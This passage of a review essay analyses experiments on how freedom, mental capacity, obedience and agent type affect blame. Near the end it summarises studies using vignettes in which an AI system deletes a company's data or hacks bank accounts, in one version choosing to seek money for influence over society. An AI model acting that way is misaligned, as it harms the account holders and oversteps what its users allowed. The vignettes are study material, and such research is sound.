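However, the die removes the player's intention as well as her freedom. If it lands on 5, she never decides to take $10, so she doesn't take it on purpose. People could excuse her for that reason alone, without thinking about freedom. The result fits the path model, in which blame is low for an unintentional loss that the person could not have prevented. It also fits the view that the die, not the player, caused the loss. The students rated only blame and punishment. Ratings of freedom, intention or causation might have helped decide between these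 explanations.

In a cleaner test, the player would take the money deliberately in both versions, and the researchers would vary only whether she could have done anything else.

### Why having no alternative reduces punishment

Martin and Cushman came closer to this by keeping the act the same and varying the alternatives. In one of their stories, a doctor treats a patient with hearing problems. Option A gives a 66% chance of full recovery and Option B a 33% chance. The doctor has a selfish reason to prefer B, because he can publish a prestigious paper if the patient fails to recover. In the version with more control, he chooses A, while in the version with less control, he has to use A because he learns that the patient is allergic to the medicine for B. In both versions, he gives the better treatment and the patient does not recover.

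This design can separate two explanations of why people punish someone less when he had no choice. They may think he did not intend the harm, or they may think he did not really cause it. If only intent mattered, the doctor with a choice should get less punishment, because he showed good intentions by passing up a chance to help his career. Instead, participants gave more punishment to agents who, like him, had a choice, with an average of 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 2.43 for those without one (d = 0.22).

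In the next experiment, people thought the agent with a choice had much more control (4.72 against 2.96) and had done more to cause the bad outcome (3.64 against 2.93). Other participants, who could also say that he intended a good outcome, gave him more credit for good intentions than they gave the agent without a choice. In the last experiment, people again gave more punishment to the doctor with a choice. The difference was slight, but they also rated that doctor's moral character higher, even though they chose more punishment.

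Intent did seem to matter in stories where the agent took the worse option and no harm followed. The average punishment was 3.26 when the agent had a choice and 1.69 when there was none, a much larger difference (d = 0.80). Taking the worse option is much stronger evidence of bad motives when a better one was available. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, though, since a doctor who gives the only treatment available does nothing wrong, even if the treatment is poor.

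Lack of choice could also reduce punishment directly, without changing perceived intent or causation. Martin and Cushman acknowledge this possibility after their first experiment, and their later experiments make it less likely but do not rule it out. The character ratings are hard to explain if lack of choice makes people more lenient in every moral judgment, but it might make them more lenient only about punishment. People saw the agent without a choice as less of a cause and assigned less punishment, but the lower causal ratings may not explain the lighter punishment. Martin and Cushman decided against a mediation analysis because moral judgments can change how people rate causation and intent.

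The causal explanation would fill a gap in Cushman's earlier theory, which gave no firm reason to blame Dana less for taking the money at gunpoint. People might feel that taking it was less her doing. This feeling may not depend only on having a gunman to blame, since lack of choice also reduced the agent's perceived causal role in the allergy story, which has no gunman.

Applying this to Dana requires some caution, because participants rated punishment, and Martin and Cushman list blame as something still to test. The doctor in the main comparison is also not a wrongdoer. This may be why perceived control differed by almost two points but punishment by only 0.4.

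### Choosing and making a difference

A person with no alternative usually can't change the outcome either, so an experiment that removes choice may instead be testing the effect of an unavoidable bad outcome. Martin and Cushman describe a 1996 experiment in which a taxi driver refuses to pick up a couple, who later drown when a bridge collapses under them. The driver was equally free to pick them up in both versions, but participants thought he had more control, had done more to cause the deaths and should pay more in damages if the couple would have survived in his taxi than if they would have died anyway.

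To separate having a choice from being able to change the result, Martin and Cushman changed their stories so that the option the agent did not take would have led to the same bad outcome. In the doctor's case, Option B became a placebo. Participants still assigned more punishment to agents who could have taken this useless option than to those who couldn't (2.43 against 2.13, d = 0.17). The effect is very small, but it suggests that having a choice matters a little even when it makes no difference to the result.

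An older study found no such effect. Gural (2000), in *Choice Making and Difference Making in the Perception of Control*, asked 290 students to imagine themselves in a story, and independently varied whether they had a choice and whether acting differently would have changed the outcome. In one version, you notice an oak tree leaning near your garage and put off reinforcing it until the next day, either because you want to run errands or because the law requires you to report for jury duty. By morning, the wind has wrecked the garage. Either the tree fell on it, and acting sooner would have saved it, or large branches did, and reinforcing the tree would not have helped.

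The students understood whether they had a choice, rating it at 5.18 when they did and 2.51 when they didn't. But choice had no significant effect on their ratings of control, responsibility or blame. Whether acting sooner would have helped did have a clear effect, accounting for about 10% of the variation in how much they blamed their own behavior. In the tree story, if acting sooner would have saved the garage, self-blame averaged 3.44 with a choice and 3.30 without one. If it wouldn't have, the averages were 2.52 and 2.38.

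These results are weak evidence against the claim that freedom matters. Choice slightly raised self-blame in both comparisons, and a study of this size would detect an effect as small as d = 0.17 only about 30% of the time. More importantly, nobody in the story does anything wrong. Leaving a tree for a day is at worst careless, and in the path model, blame for such an accident depends mainly on whether the person could and should have prevented it. Gural found that self-blame depended on something close to whether the person could have prevented the accident. It is still odd that students who had to go to court blamed themselves nearly as much as those who ran errands, but people may judge themselves differently from how they judge others.

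### Acting under orders

Studies of people who imagine or experience obeying orders have also produced conflicting results. In the five experiments in *Feelings of Culpability* (2021), 1,490 participants imagined programming a self-driving car for an accident in which it must spare either the driver or pedestrians, or being a mayor who had to set COVID-19 policy. Some made the decision themselves, and others followed a superior's instructions. After a tragic outcome, those who had followed instructions felt more culpable than those who had decided for themselves, which surprised the researchers. By contrast, Scientific American reported on a laboratory study by Patrick Haggard's team in which volunteers said they felt less responsible when they acted under orders.

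People tend to hold the person in charge more responsible. *When Rites Go Wrong* (Drout, 1993) cites earlier findings that observers consider an authority who orders harm more responsible and punishable than the subordinate who obeys. This may be partly because superiors often have more expertise as well as more power. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) similarly found that a company that made the decisions about a faulty rig seemed more responsible for an oil spill than the company that installed it. But people who carried out someone else's decision still got blame for bad outcomes.

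None of this shows that an order reduces the subordinate's blame. The superior may get more blame because he started it, while the subordinate may get as much as he would have for acting alone. To test whether an order reduces blame, we need to compare someone who obeys one with someone who does the same thing on his own initiative. *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity* describes surveys from 1993 in the United States, Russia and Japan, with vignettes in which the person obeys an order, acts on his own initiative or goes along with his peers.

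The surveys also indicate that people differ in how they treat obedience. Hamilton and Sanders, in *Corporate Crime Through Citizens' Eyes*, analyzed judgments of corporate wrongdoing by about 600 people each in Washington, Tokyo and Moscow. Education was more closely related to these judgments than social class was. In Washington, but not in the other two cities, its effect worked through people's attitudes toward obedience and corporate accountability. Whether an order seems like a serious constraint or a poor excuse may therefore depend on whether someone thinks employees should obey or refuse.

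A subordinate can also have less mental capacity than the person in authority. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people gave authorities most of the blame for harm by their subordinates, except when the subordinate was an employee. The researchers suggest this was because the employee was a fully autonomous adult. Such an adult has both more freedom and more mental capacity than most other subordinates, so we can't tell from this exception which of the two mattered.

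### Removing freedom by degrees

In the remaining experiment, Monroe and colleagues varied how badly something had impaired an attacker's free will. In a pretest, 55 people rated his free will from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "not sure". The averages were 6.60 with no impairment, 6.16 with a weak one, 5.73 with a moderate one and 4.51 with a strong one. Even when the impairment was strong, people on average still leaned toward thinking he had free will. In the main study, 282 people recruited online each read one story. The level of impairment had an eta squared of .34 for blame and .38 for the attacker's perceived capacity for choice.

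In the mediation analysis, adding the choice ratings reduced the coefficient linking the stories to blame from .80 to .35. The difference of .45, or 56% of the total effect, is the indirect effect through perceived choice. It equals the coefficient linking the stories to perceived choice multiplied by the one linking perceived choice to blame. The second coefficient was .55, so the first must have been about .82. If the researchers numbered the four levels in equal steps, each step toward full free will raised perceived choice by about .82 points, and each extra point of perceived choice went with .55 more points of blame.

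They also divided up the variation in blame. The stories and the choice ratings together explained 53% of it:

- 26% was common to the stories and the choice ratings.
- 23% went with the choice ratings alone.
- 4% went with the stories alone.

Monroe and colleagues point out that choice ratings explained more than five times as much as the stories did (23% versus 4%). This comparison makes perceived choice look more important than the experiment can establish, because the 23% reflects differences that the level of impairment doesn't account for. For example, two people may read the same story, and one may see more choice in it and also blame the attacker more. Seeing more choice may have made her blame him more, or she may have disliked him more and answered both questions accordingly.

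The 26% is more informative because the researchers assigned the stories at random, but it does not establish the causal order either. The published figures imply a correlation of about .54 between the level of impairment and perceived choice, which is enough to run the analysis in reverse, with the stories changing blame and blame then changing perceived choice. Blame would then account for a little under 60% of the stories' effect on perceived choice, compared with 56% for the published analysis, so the two causal orders fit the data about equally well.

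The researchers varied which question came first, but people can decide whom to blame before they answer either one. Blame could plausibly come first, since Phillips and Knobe's experiment with a ship captain suggests that moral judgments can change how forced an act seems.

Suppose the published order is nevertheless correct, and people blamed the impaired attacker less because they thought he had less choice. His impairments affected him, whereas a hijacker or an allergic patient changes only the situation. If the impairments were brief, like Jan's seizure, the result supports the claim that freedom matters. If they were lasting, it is also evidence that capacity matters, because capacity affects how free a person seems.

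## Experiments that vary a person's mental ability

Other experiments test the claim that mental capacity doesn't matter by varying how well a person's mind works. Comparing Dana in the free case to Dana with dementia would be a test of this kind.

### Ability and effort in the classroom

Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, asked 20 male university students to imagine they were grade-school teachers giving feedback on an exam. Each student learned whether a pupil had ability, whether he had made an effort and how well he had done, from excellent to clear failure. The student could give the pupil up to five gold stars as a reward, up to five red stars as a punishment, or nothing. Every student judged all 20 combinations of ability, effort and exam result.

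Pupils who had tried got more gold stars and fewer red ones than those who had not. Pupils with low ability also got kinder feedback than able pupils with the same result and effort. Among pupils who had not tried, ability affected the punishment for failing more than the reward for doing well.

Weiner and Kukla repeated the experiment with high school students from a poorer community and with student teachers. The table gives partial eta squared for each factor, calculated from the published statistics.

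| Participants | Effort | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 male university students | .57 | .56 |
| 18 male high school students | .67 | below .06 |
| 47 female student teachers | .69 | .27 |

The claim that people condemn laziness and not low ability could mean two things. One is that ability is irrelevant, so two lazy pupils who fail should get the same number of red stars however bright they are. The high school students gave such pupils nearly the same number. There were only 18 of these students, but if ability had mattered as much to them as to the student teachers, an effect of ability this small would occur only about 6% of the time.

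The other possibility is that low ability excuses failure because pupils can't help it. A lazy pupil with low ability should then be treated more mildly than a lazy pupil with high ability, as happened in the other two experiments. Weiner (1980), later summarizing his own work in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that pupils who failed through low effort despite high ability were punished most. If ability were irrelevant, lazy pupils with low ability would be punished just as much.

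Alam and Gill cite this work as evidence that freedom of action affects blame. They describe teachers as harsher on students who could have tried but didn't than on students with equally low scores and low IQs, who cannot choose to be smarter. But if the students with low IQs did try, this comparison changes both effort and ability. Effort is also different from freedom, because a pupil who studies and one who doesn't may be equally free to do either. Ability bears most directly on the claim, and it mattered in two of the three experiments.

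These experiments are weak evidence about blame. Failing an exam is not a moral wrong, although Weiner and Kukla suggest that people react to wasted talent "as though it were immoral not to utilize one's capacities". Participants may also have used the stars to motivate pupils, which would make sense for effort but not for ability, because ability changes little over time. And they may have inferred effort from ability, since a bright pupil who fails outright has probably worked less than a weaker pupil who does.

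Another 41 student teachers imagined being the pupil and rated how much pride or shame they would feel. Ability affected these ratings more than effort did, and the student teachers expected to feel most ashamed of failing when they had the ability to pass.

### Mental illness and brain damage

Severe mental illness greatly reduces blame. *Morally excused but socially excluded* (de Vel-Palumbo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which a 25-year-old man named Jeff pushes a stranger off a pedestrian bridge and leaves the victim paralyzed. Jeff pleads guilty in one version, while in the other a judge finds him not guilty by reason of insanity because schizophrenia had caused psychotic delusions. He is distressed and remorseful in both.

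In the first experiment, 168 people judged Jeff at the time of his trial. Blame averaged 4.76 out of 5 when he pleaded guilty and 3.23 when he was insane (d = 1.84). In the second experiment, with 248 people, the averages were 4.63 and 3.42 (d = 1.23). Both effects are at least as large as that of letting a die decide how much money a player takes.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that capacity is irrelevant, but two features of the story may exaggerate the effect of capacity. Participants learned that a judge had excused Jeff, and some may have deferred to the verdict. Delusions also change what a person believes. If participants supposed that Jeff thought the stranger was attacking him, Cushman's theory would predict less blame even if they ignored his capacity.

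The researchers also tested whether perceived "moral agency" explained the drop in blame. In the first experiment, they measured it by asking how willful and intentional Jeff was, whether he could freely choose his actions, whether he knew right from wrong, and whether he understood how his behavior affected others. Perceived moral agency accounted for 0.49 of the 1.52-point drop, or about a third. In the second experiment, they replaced "willful" and "intentional" with questions about self-control and the ability to plan, and added one about awareness of social norms. With this measure, perceived moral agency accounted for only 0.17 of the 1.21-point drop, or 14%.

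So most of the drop remained after controlling for perceived agency. The part that agency explained is ambiguous, because the scale combines freedom with understanding. Someone who thought that Jeff chose freely without knowing right from wrong could give him the same total score as someone who thought that he knew right from wrong but did not choose freely.

A separate scale in the first experiment comes closer to measuring perceived freedom. It included questions about whether Jeff could inhibit negative impulses and whether he had the power to refrain from hurting others. At the time of the trial, he scored 2.80 when he was insane and 2.78 when he pleaded guilty. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that people excused the insane Jeff without thinking him any less able to hold back. That fits the idea that capacity is a gate better than the idea that it works through perceived freedom.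 But the scale was unreliable, since answers to its three questions were only weakly related. The researchers also point out that both versions of Jeff had just done something that suggests poor restraint, which may have hidden a difference between them.

Other work does find that disorders reduce perceived freedom. De Vel-Palumbo and colleagues describe an experiment by Monahan and Hood in which people ascribed less free will and less blame to violent offenders with a history of psychological disorder. People may have blamed these offenders less because they saw them as less free, or the disorder may have affected the two judgments separately.

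Alam and Gill describe an experiment in which participants read about Robert Harris, a real double murderer. Some also read a fictitious report that a traumatic birth had damaged his brain. Those who read the report blamed him less, and their perception that he had limited freedom to act otherwise accounted for the effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that mental capacity affects blame through perceived freedom. As in other mediation analyses, though, blame could have influenced perceived freedom.

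*Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* tested how biological explanations of an offender's behavior affected German law students' judgments of a manslaughter case. Students rated the offender less legally responsible if he had a brain injury (2.05) than if they read no biological explanation (2.29), a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. They also ascribed less free will to him. The difference in free will did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance (p = .043), but it was roughly a third of a standard deviation if the groups were about the same size. The experiment therefore does not show that brain injury reduced responsibility without reducing perceived freedom. In addition, law students might judge legal responsibility by legal rules rather than by how much blame they think the man deserves.

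The origin of a disorder can also affect blame. *I was Born this Way* reports two experiments, with 244 and 387 participants, on offenders whose mental disorder predisposed them to antisocial behavior. Participants blamed the offenders more if the disorder was genetic than if it came from childhood abuse or an accident. The researchers predicted this because they think people blame wrongdoers less when they see them as victims. Some of the leniency in studies of brain damage may therefore come from sympathy for an injured person rather than a judgment about what he can understand or control.

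### Weak self-control

A milder impairment has a much smaller effect. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* (Blakey and Kremsmayer, 2018) uses a vignette in which a man attacks his neighbor with a hammer. The neighbor's lawnmower has just cracked his window with a stone, and he has found flirtatious messages from the neighbor on his girlfriend's phone. Depending on the version, a psychologist testifies that the attacker normally has as much control over his impulses as the average person, or half as much.

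The main analysis compared about 600 people who read one of these testimonies. They thought the attack was more the man's fault if he normally had good self-control (5.82) than if he was normally impulsive (5.51), a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was larger, about 0.4 standard deviations, when they rated whether he could have resisted the impulse. On the paper's stated scale of 1 to 6, fault ratings with averages this high couldn't vary as much as the paper reports, so the real scale was probably longer. This doesn't affect the standardized difference.

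Blakey and Kremsmayer tested two explanations for the difference in fault. When the man normally had good self-control, people gave "free choice" a larger role in causing the attack and were less likely to think that they would have done the same with his genes and life experiences. Both explanations received statistical support, and the remaining direct effect was not significant (p = .144), as would be expected under full mediation. However, if the published coefficients are in rating points, free choice accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.31-point difference and the other belief for 0.06. The study could not establish whether the remaining 0.18 points, more than the two combined, were real or due to chance. Participants had also rated fault before they answered the questions about free choice.

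The experiment did not directly tell participants whether the impulsive man was unable to control himself. Many may have thought that he could have used more than half the normal amount of control but chose not to. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that capacity itself matters little.

Participants who read about the man's self-control in terms of his frontal lobes thought his poor self-control was less his fault than did those who read a purely psychological description (2.50 versus 3.23). But they did not think the attack was any less his fault. People can apparently excuse someone for being impulsive and still blame him for acting impulsively.

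### Blame and the length of a sentence

The attacker's usual self-control had no significant effect on his prison sentence, which averaged between 8.3 and 8.7 years in all four versions. De Vel-Palumbo and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how long people wanted to detain Jeff, even though they thought he deserved much less punishment when he was insane. An experiment that measured only prison sentences could easily miss an effect of capacity on blame.

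Blakey and Kremsmayer describe work by Cheung and Heine that helps explain this. Participants read either a genetic or an environmental explanation of why an offender tended to respond violently to provocation. The genetic explanation made him seem less in conscious control, which went with shorter sentences, but also more likely to offend again, which went with longer ones. In two of the three experiments, the two explanations led to about the same sentences overall. Similarly, people thought Jeff was more dangerous after his release if he had been insane. They might have wanted to lock him up for safety or treatment while blaming him less.

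### Addiction

Addiction lies somewhere between a constraint and an impaired ability. Vonasch, Clark and colleagues (2017) found in *Ordinary people associate addiction with loss of free will* that people think drugs undermine free will. People also use this belief selectively, ascribing less free will to their own bad actions than to their good ones. These findings do not establish whether people blame an addicted person less for a given wrong.

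Rise and Halkjelsvik (2019), in *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility*, asked 45 Americans how morally responsible addicts would be for their addiction if various descriptions of it were true. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average was 2.51 for "a mental disorder", 2.76 for "a brain disease", 2.98 for "an irresistible desire" and 3.58 for "a form of reduced willpower".

Reduced willpower is clearly a lack of mental ability, yet it brought the highest rating of the eight descriptions. In a survey of about 2,000 Norwegians, people likewise held addicts slightly more responsible for becoming addicted to a substance if they saw that addiction as reduced willpower or reduced rationality, and slightly less if they saw it as a disease. People may think that someone with weak willpower could still try harder, but that no one can avoid having a disease by trying. This resembles the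 classroom experiments, where low ability was a better excuse than low effort. It suggests that people accept an impairment as an excuse only if it seems outside the person's control.

In their third study, Rise and Halkjelsvik gave some of the 1,062 participants a text about how drugs change the brain. This lowered ratings of moral responsibility by 0.44 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was 0.25 points if the text also described the planning involved in getting and using a drug. Participants also held users 0.37 points more responsible for what they did to satisfy an addiction than for being addicted.

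These differences are small, and the researchers did not measure perceived freedom, so we can't tell whether it accounted for them. They cite an earlier experiment that did measure perceived volition. In that experiment, a text about the brain combined with brain images reduced the volition people ascribed to cocaine addicts, but had no significant effect on a separate measure of responsibility. The information may have changed perceived freedom too little to affect judgments of responsibility, or the two judgments may be partly independent.

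### What the person knew

Knowledge is different from mental capacity, but people need some ability to understand and foresee things to know what their acts will lead to. Capacity could therefore affect blame by affecting what a person knows.

In *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, Gilbert, Tenney, Holland and Spellman report three experiments on actors who did the same thing and meant no harm. Participants thought an actor with relevant knowledge had done more to cause the outcome. They also imagined more ways this actor could have made things turn out differently, and these thoughts accounted for the higher causal ratings. The researchers use this to explain why knowledgeable people get more blame.

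Suppose Dana closes the till normally, but the catch slips and a stranger empties the drawer. If she once repaired the catch and knows that it sticks, people can easily think of ways she could have prevented the loss, such as checking the drawer or putting a box in front of it. If she doesn't know about the catch, she could physically have done the same things but had no reason to. Knowing about the catch makes her seem better able to prevent the loss, even though her situation is the same.

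A person's situation can also affect what others think he could have done. Alam and Gill describe a study in which oxygen tanks in a man's shed contributed to an explosion that killed a neighbor. People blamed him more if he kept the tanks for his business than if his daughter needed them for a respiratory disease. This may be because people can more easily imagine a businessman storing his tanks somewhere else. They may also have admired the father's motive, but the example suggests that knowledge and constraint could both change blame by changing what people think the person could have done.

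This supports the idea that mental capacity sometimes matters because it affects perceived options. But this explanation fits unintended harm better than a deliberate theft like Dana's.

### Varying ability and constraint together

Unlike the four till cases, none of these experiments varies both a person's mental ability and an outside constraint. Weiner and Kukla varied ability along with effort, which is a choice rather than a constraint. Blakey and Kremsmayer came closer, because they varied self-control and measured perceived free choice, but nobody forces the attacker in their study to do anything.

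Researchers can test the strict reading without such a design, and the large drop in blame for Jeff counts against it. But experiments like the one about Jeff measure only the sum of *c* and *d* in the equation for the till cases. Suppose blame is 7 in the free case, 4 at gunpoint and 4 with dementia. If the two effects simply add up, blame in the double case is 1 and *d* is 0. If dementia removes all the blame that the gun could remove, blame in the double case is 4, so *b* and *c* are both 0 and *d* is 3. The first three ratings are the same either way, so researchers need the double case to tell whether capacity has its own effect on blame or matters only when the person is free.

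It would also be unfair to conclude from effect sizes in separate experiments that freedom matters more than capacity. Being threatened with four machine guns is an extreme constraint, while having half the normal self-control is a modest impairment. If the impairment were schizophrenia, capacity could easily have the larger effect. Researchers would need to choose a threat and an impairment of similar severity, perhaps by asking a separate group how much each one limits a person.

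Another problem is that Dana has dementia, and none of the experiments above involves dementia, intellectual disability or childhood. Jeff's schizophrenia is the closest in severity, but he had delusions and an official verdict in his favor. Low ability in the classroom experiments meant being bad at schoolwork, which hardly affects whether a pupil can tell right from wrong. Children and people with intellectual disabilities may understand some norms and not others, so Malle and colleagues would expect people to blame them to some extent.

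## Experiments that compare humans with robots and AI

Because Dana is a person, participants will assume that she knows stealing is wrong and could have walked away, unless the story denies it. They make fewer of these assumptions about robots and other invented agents, so researchers can give an agent one feature and withhold another. For example, an agent can have a soul but no control over its actions, or a human mind in a machine's body. Researchers could also separate capacity from freedom by describing an agent with an excellent mind whose every movement somebody else directs, but most of the experiments below compare humans with machines, which people may see as both less free and less able.

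### Souls and control

Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014), in *Bringing Free Will Down to Earth*, tested whether people blame wrongdoers for having souls or for being able to choose. Brown University describes two experiments. In Experiment 1, 197 people recruited online each read about one of five agents:

- a normal human
- an "akratic" human, who cannot use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
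- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

Participants read about seven transgressions of varying seriousness and rated how much the agent was to blame for each. They then answered questions about whether the agent could choose, could form intentions and had a soul.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), participants blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, followed by the AI in a human body, the akratic human and the robot. Even the robot's blame rating was close to the midpoint of the scale. Participants generally thought that both humans had souls but that only the normal one had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will, but most thought it had no soul.

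Having a human body evidently isn't enough to draw much blame, because participants blamed the AI in a human body less than the cyborg. Being human isn't enough either, because they blamed the akratic human less than the AI.

Experiment 2, with 124 new participants, used four agents that covered every combination of soul and choice.

| | Can choose | Cannot choose |
|---|---|---|
| Has a soul | Normal human | Akratic human |
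| Has no soul | Cyborg | Robot |

Although 68% of these participants believed in souls, whether they thought an agent had one explained only 7% of the variation in how much free will they ascribed to it and none of the variation in blame. In-Mind reports the same figures for souls and uncaused causation without naming the experiment, but the match suggests it was the second. Choice explained much more of the variation, 41% for free will and, as mentioned earlier, 52% for blame. Soul and choice together explained some further variation that the researchers could not assign to either one, and nearly all of it came from the robot, which had neither a soul nor choice.

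These results are strong evidence that people can blame a wrongdoer without believing he has a soul. But they don't separate the role of freedom from that of mental capacity. The best predictors of blame were whether the agent could choose intentionally, which is largely a mental capacity, and whether it was free from others' control, which is a kind of freedom.

The low blame for the akratic human is better evidence that capacity matters. Nobody threatens him or gives him orders, but he lacks the ability to control his conduct, which is part of mental capacity. On the strict reading of the claim, people should therefore blame him as much as the normal human. His impairment is also much more severe than that of the impulsive attacker in Blakey and Kremsmayer's study.

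However, if the akratic human's thoughts have no effect on what he does, participants may see his acts as unintentional, like Jan's movements during her seizure. Participants also thought he had no free will, so his incapacity may have reduced blame by making him seem less free. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the idea that capacity is a gate.

It would have helped to include a cyborg with a healthy human brain whose limbs someone else steers by remote control. It would understand what was happening but be unable to change it. Comparing it with the ordinary cyborg would show how freedom to act affects judgments of responsibility when the mind is intact, although the steered cyborg would also not be acting intentionally. A cyborg that obeys under threat of destruction would avoid that problem.

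### Planning, self-control and responsibility

Researchers also ask people what abilities various beings have and compare the answers with how responsible people think those beings are. Ladak and colleagues trace this work to a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in which people compared the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions. The researchers called one agency, which covers abilities such as planning and acting, and the other experience, which covers sensations and feelings. Agency in this sense is much closer to mental capacity than to freedom. People thought the robot had more agency than a young chimpanzee and less than a five-year-old child, but about as much experience as a dead person.

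People judged characters with more agency to be more capable of doing right or wrong, and characters with more experience to be more capable of being wronged. So people who think a being can plan and control itself also tend to think it can be responsible for what it does.

Ladak and colleagues repeated this with 975 Americans and 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. Participants rated half of the entities from 0 to 100 on planning and self-control, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into an agency score. Participants also rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers averaged these two ratings into a moral agency score.

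An adult human scored 94 on both scales. AI systems with higher agency scores tended to have higher moral agency scores, but the relationship was weaker than among the other entities. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of any AI system (39) but a relatively low moral agency score. A Tesla self-driving car had the highest moral agency score of the AI systems (55), about the same as a chimpanzee's. Cicero may plan better than a car, but a car can more easily kill someone, so people may have been thinking partly about how much harm each system could do.

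These surveys only weakly support the idea that capacity matters. They did not include questions about freedom, and beings that can plan usually also seem freer than beings that can't. Ladak and colleagues also did not ask how much anyone was to blame for a particular act.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 mock jurors divide legal fault for particular accidents involving AI, such as a system that deletes a company's data. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 36% put some fault on the AI system itself. Jurors who thought that AI systems could plan and control themselves gave them hardly any more fault than other jurors did (correlation .12, confidence interval −.02 to .25).

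This result can be reconciled with the surveys because the jurors rated the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. A juror might think her own chatbot has no self-control and still believe the system in the case acted on its own. The result rules out a strong link between fault and people's general view of AI minds, but leaves open whether the perceived abilities of a particular system affect how much people blame it.

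The same experiment gives better support for capacity to prevent. Jurors said whether the victim, the user and the company had each contributed to the harm, whether they had an obligation to prevent it and whether they could have. Nguyen and colleagues then compared pairs of parties who had contributed unintentionally. After jurors learned that they could not assign fault to the AI system, the party that met more of the other two conditions, obligation and capacity, got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. Randomly shuffling the fault shares would give 58%. This fits the path model, but the ranking counts obligation and capacity equally, so it does not show how much capacity matters by itself.

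### Whether a robot has to feel

People might also refuse to blame robots because they think robots feel nothing. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes an experiment by Joshua Shepherd about a humanoid robot named Sal who finds a wallet and steals it. Participants who read that such robots were conscious tended to think Sal was free and blameworthy, while those who read that the robots weren't conscious tended not to. But the unconscious robots also could not consciously deliberate, so Sal may have seemed less able to think about the theft as well as unable to feel anything.

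In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues asked students about robots that look and act exactly like people. One robot apologizes after spilling water on someone, and another frees a dog's trapped paw. Other students read about humans who did the same things. The final sample was 324 students. They rated the robots much lower than the humans on free will (d ≈ 1.5) and moral responsibility (d ≈ 1.25), with both effect sizes calculated from the published statistics. They also thought the robots were much less able to reason and feel emotions. Because all these ratings differed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which difference made the robots seem less responsible.

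The researchers also varied whether the robots had learned how to behave or had been programmed with all the necessary knowledge. Students did not rate the programmed robots as having significantly less free will, and no other rating differed significantly either. They may have assumed that robots only follow programs, whatever the story says. Because the variation did not change perceived freedom, it can't show whether perceived freedom affects judgments of responsibility.

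In the second study, with 278 students, all the robots again behaved like people. Some really felt pain, saw colors and experienced emotions, while others only appeared to. Students ascribed slightly more free will to the robots that really had these experiences (0.31 points on a seven-point scale, or d of about 0.24). They did not rate these robots significantly higher on responsibility or reasoning.

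This result is at most weak evidence against the idea that perceived freedom drives responsibility. Ratings of free will rose while ratings of responsibility and the ability to reason changed little, which fits the view that responsibility depends on the ability to reason. But the increase in free will was small and only just significant, and an effect of the same size on responsibility could easily have gone undetected in a sample of 278. Shepherd's larger effect on blame might be due to the difference in deliberation, which Nahmias and colleagues left out of their descriptions.

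The researchers also found that ratings of the robots' emotions accounted for nearly all of the increase in free will ratings. Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret mattered most, while the ability to experience sounds and smells had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that people see an agent as free only if its choices can matter to it, which requires feelings. Like other mediation analyses, however, this one can't rule out that students first decided that a robot was free and then supposed that it could feel guilt.

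The ability to feel is mental, but it is not part of mental capacity as the term is used here. People could reasonably think that a robot fully understands the rules against theft but doesn't care about them.

### AI systems that follow instructions

Experiments on AI systems can vary freedom more directly by changing how much the system decides for itself. In the second study in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI system hacks into bank accounts in three versions of a story. In the first, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user tells it only to make money, and it decides to hack. In the third, it also chooses the goal of making money, because money would give it more influence over society.

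Just over 50 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100. Readers gave the AI system 47 when the user told it to hack, 74 when it chose the method and 73 when it also chose the goal. They gave the user 87, 50 and 49 in the same three versions.

The AI system's skills were the same throughout, so the rise from 47 to 74 supports the claim that freedom matters. But the instruction also changes whose idea the crime was. When the user asks only for money, he may intend nothing illegal, and the AI system alone decides to commit a crime. More surprisingly, blame does not rise further in the third version, although the AI system has more freedom and a worse motive than in the second. People may care only whether it chose the harmful act, however much else it chose.

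In their third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table gives average blame in both arrangements.

| | Gives the instruction | Does the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| *Instruction is to make money by hacking* | | |
| Human instructs AI | 87 (human) | 47 (AI) |
| AI instructs human | 57 (AI) | 87 (human) |
| *Instruction is only to make money* | | |
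| Human instructs AI | 50 (human) | 74 (AI) |
| AI instructs human | 26 (AI) | 94 (human) |

Being told to hack reduced blame by 26 points for an AI system and by only 7 for a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to disobey, and so infer that a human who complies probably shares the intention behind the instruction. This is a good argument that freedom matters, because the same instruction seems to excuse an agent more when it seems less able to refuse.

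When the hackers were told only to make money, not to commit a crime, people still gave the human 20 points more blame than the AI. They may think that programming limits an AI system's freedom even without an order to commit a crime, or that an AI system understands less about what it is doing. The experiment did not measure either belief, but people rated the human as better able to foresee the losses (81 against 69), which suggests a perceived difference in capacity.

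The foresight ratings may be unreliable. The AI system's rating fell to 52 when the user explicitly told it to hack, even though the instruction did not make the losses harder to foresee. Participants may have given lower ratings on every question to an agent they blamed less. The comparison between human and AI hackers also combines two studies, whose participants had average ages of 45 and 38. Random assignment therefore supports the drops of 26 and 7 points, but not the 20-point gap.

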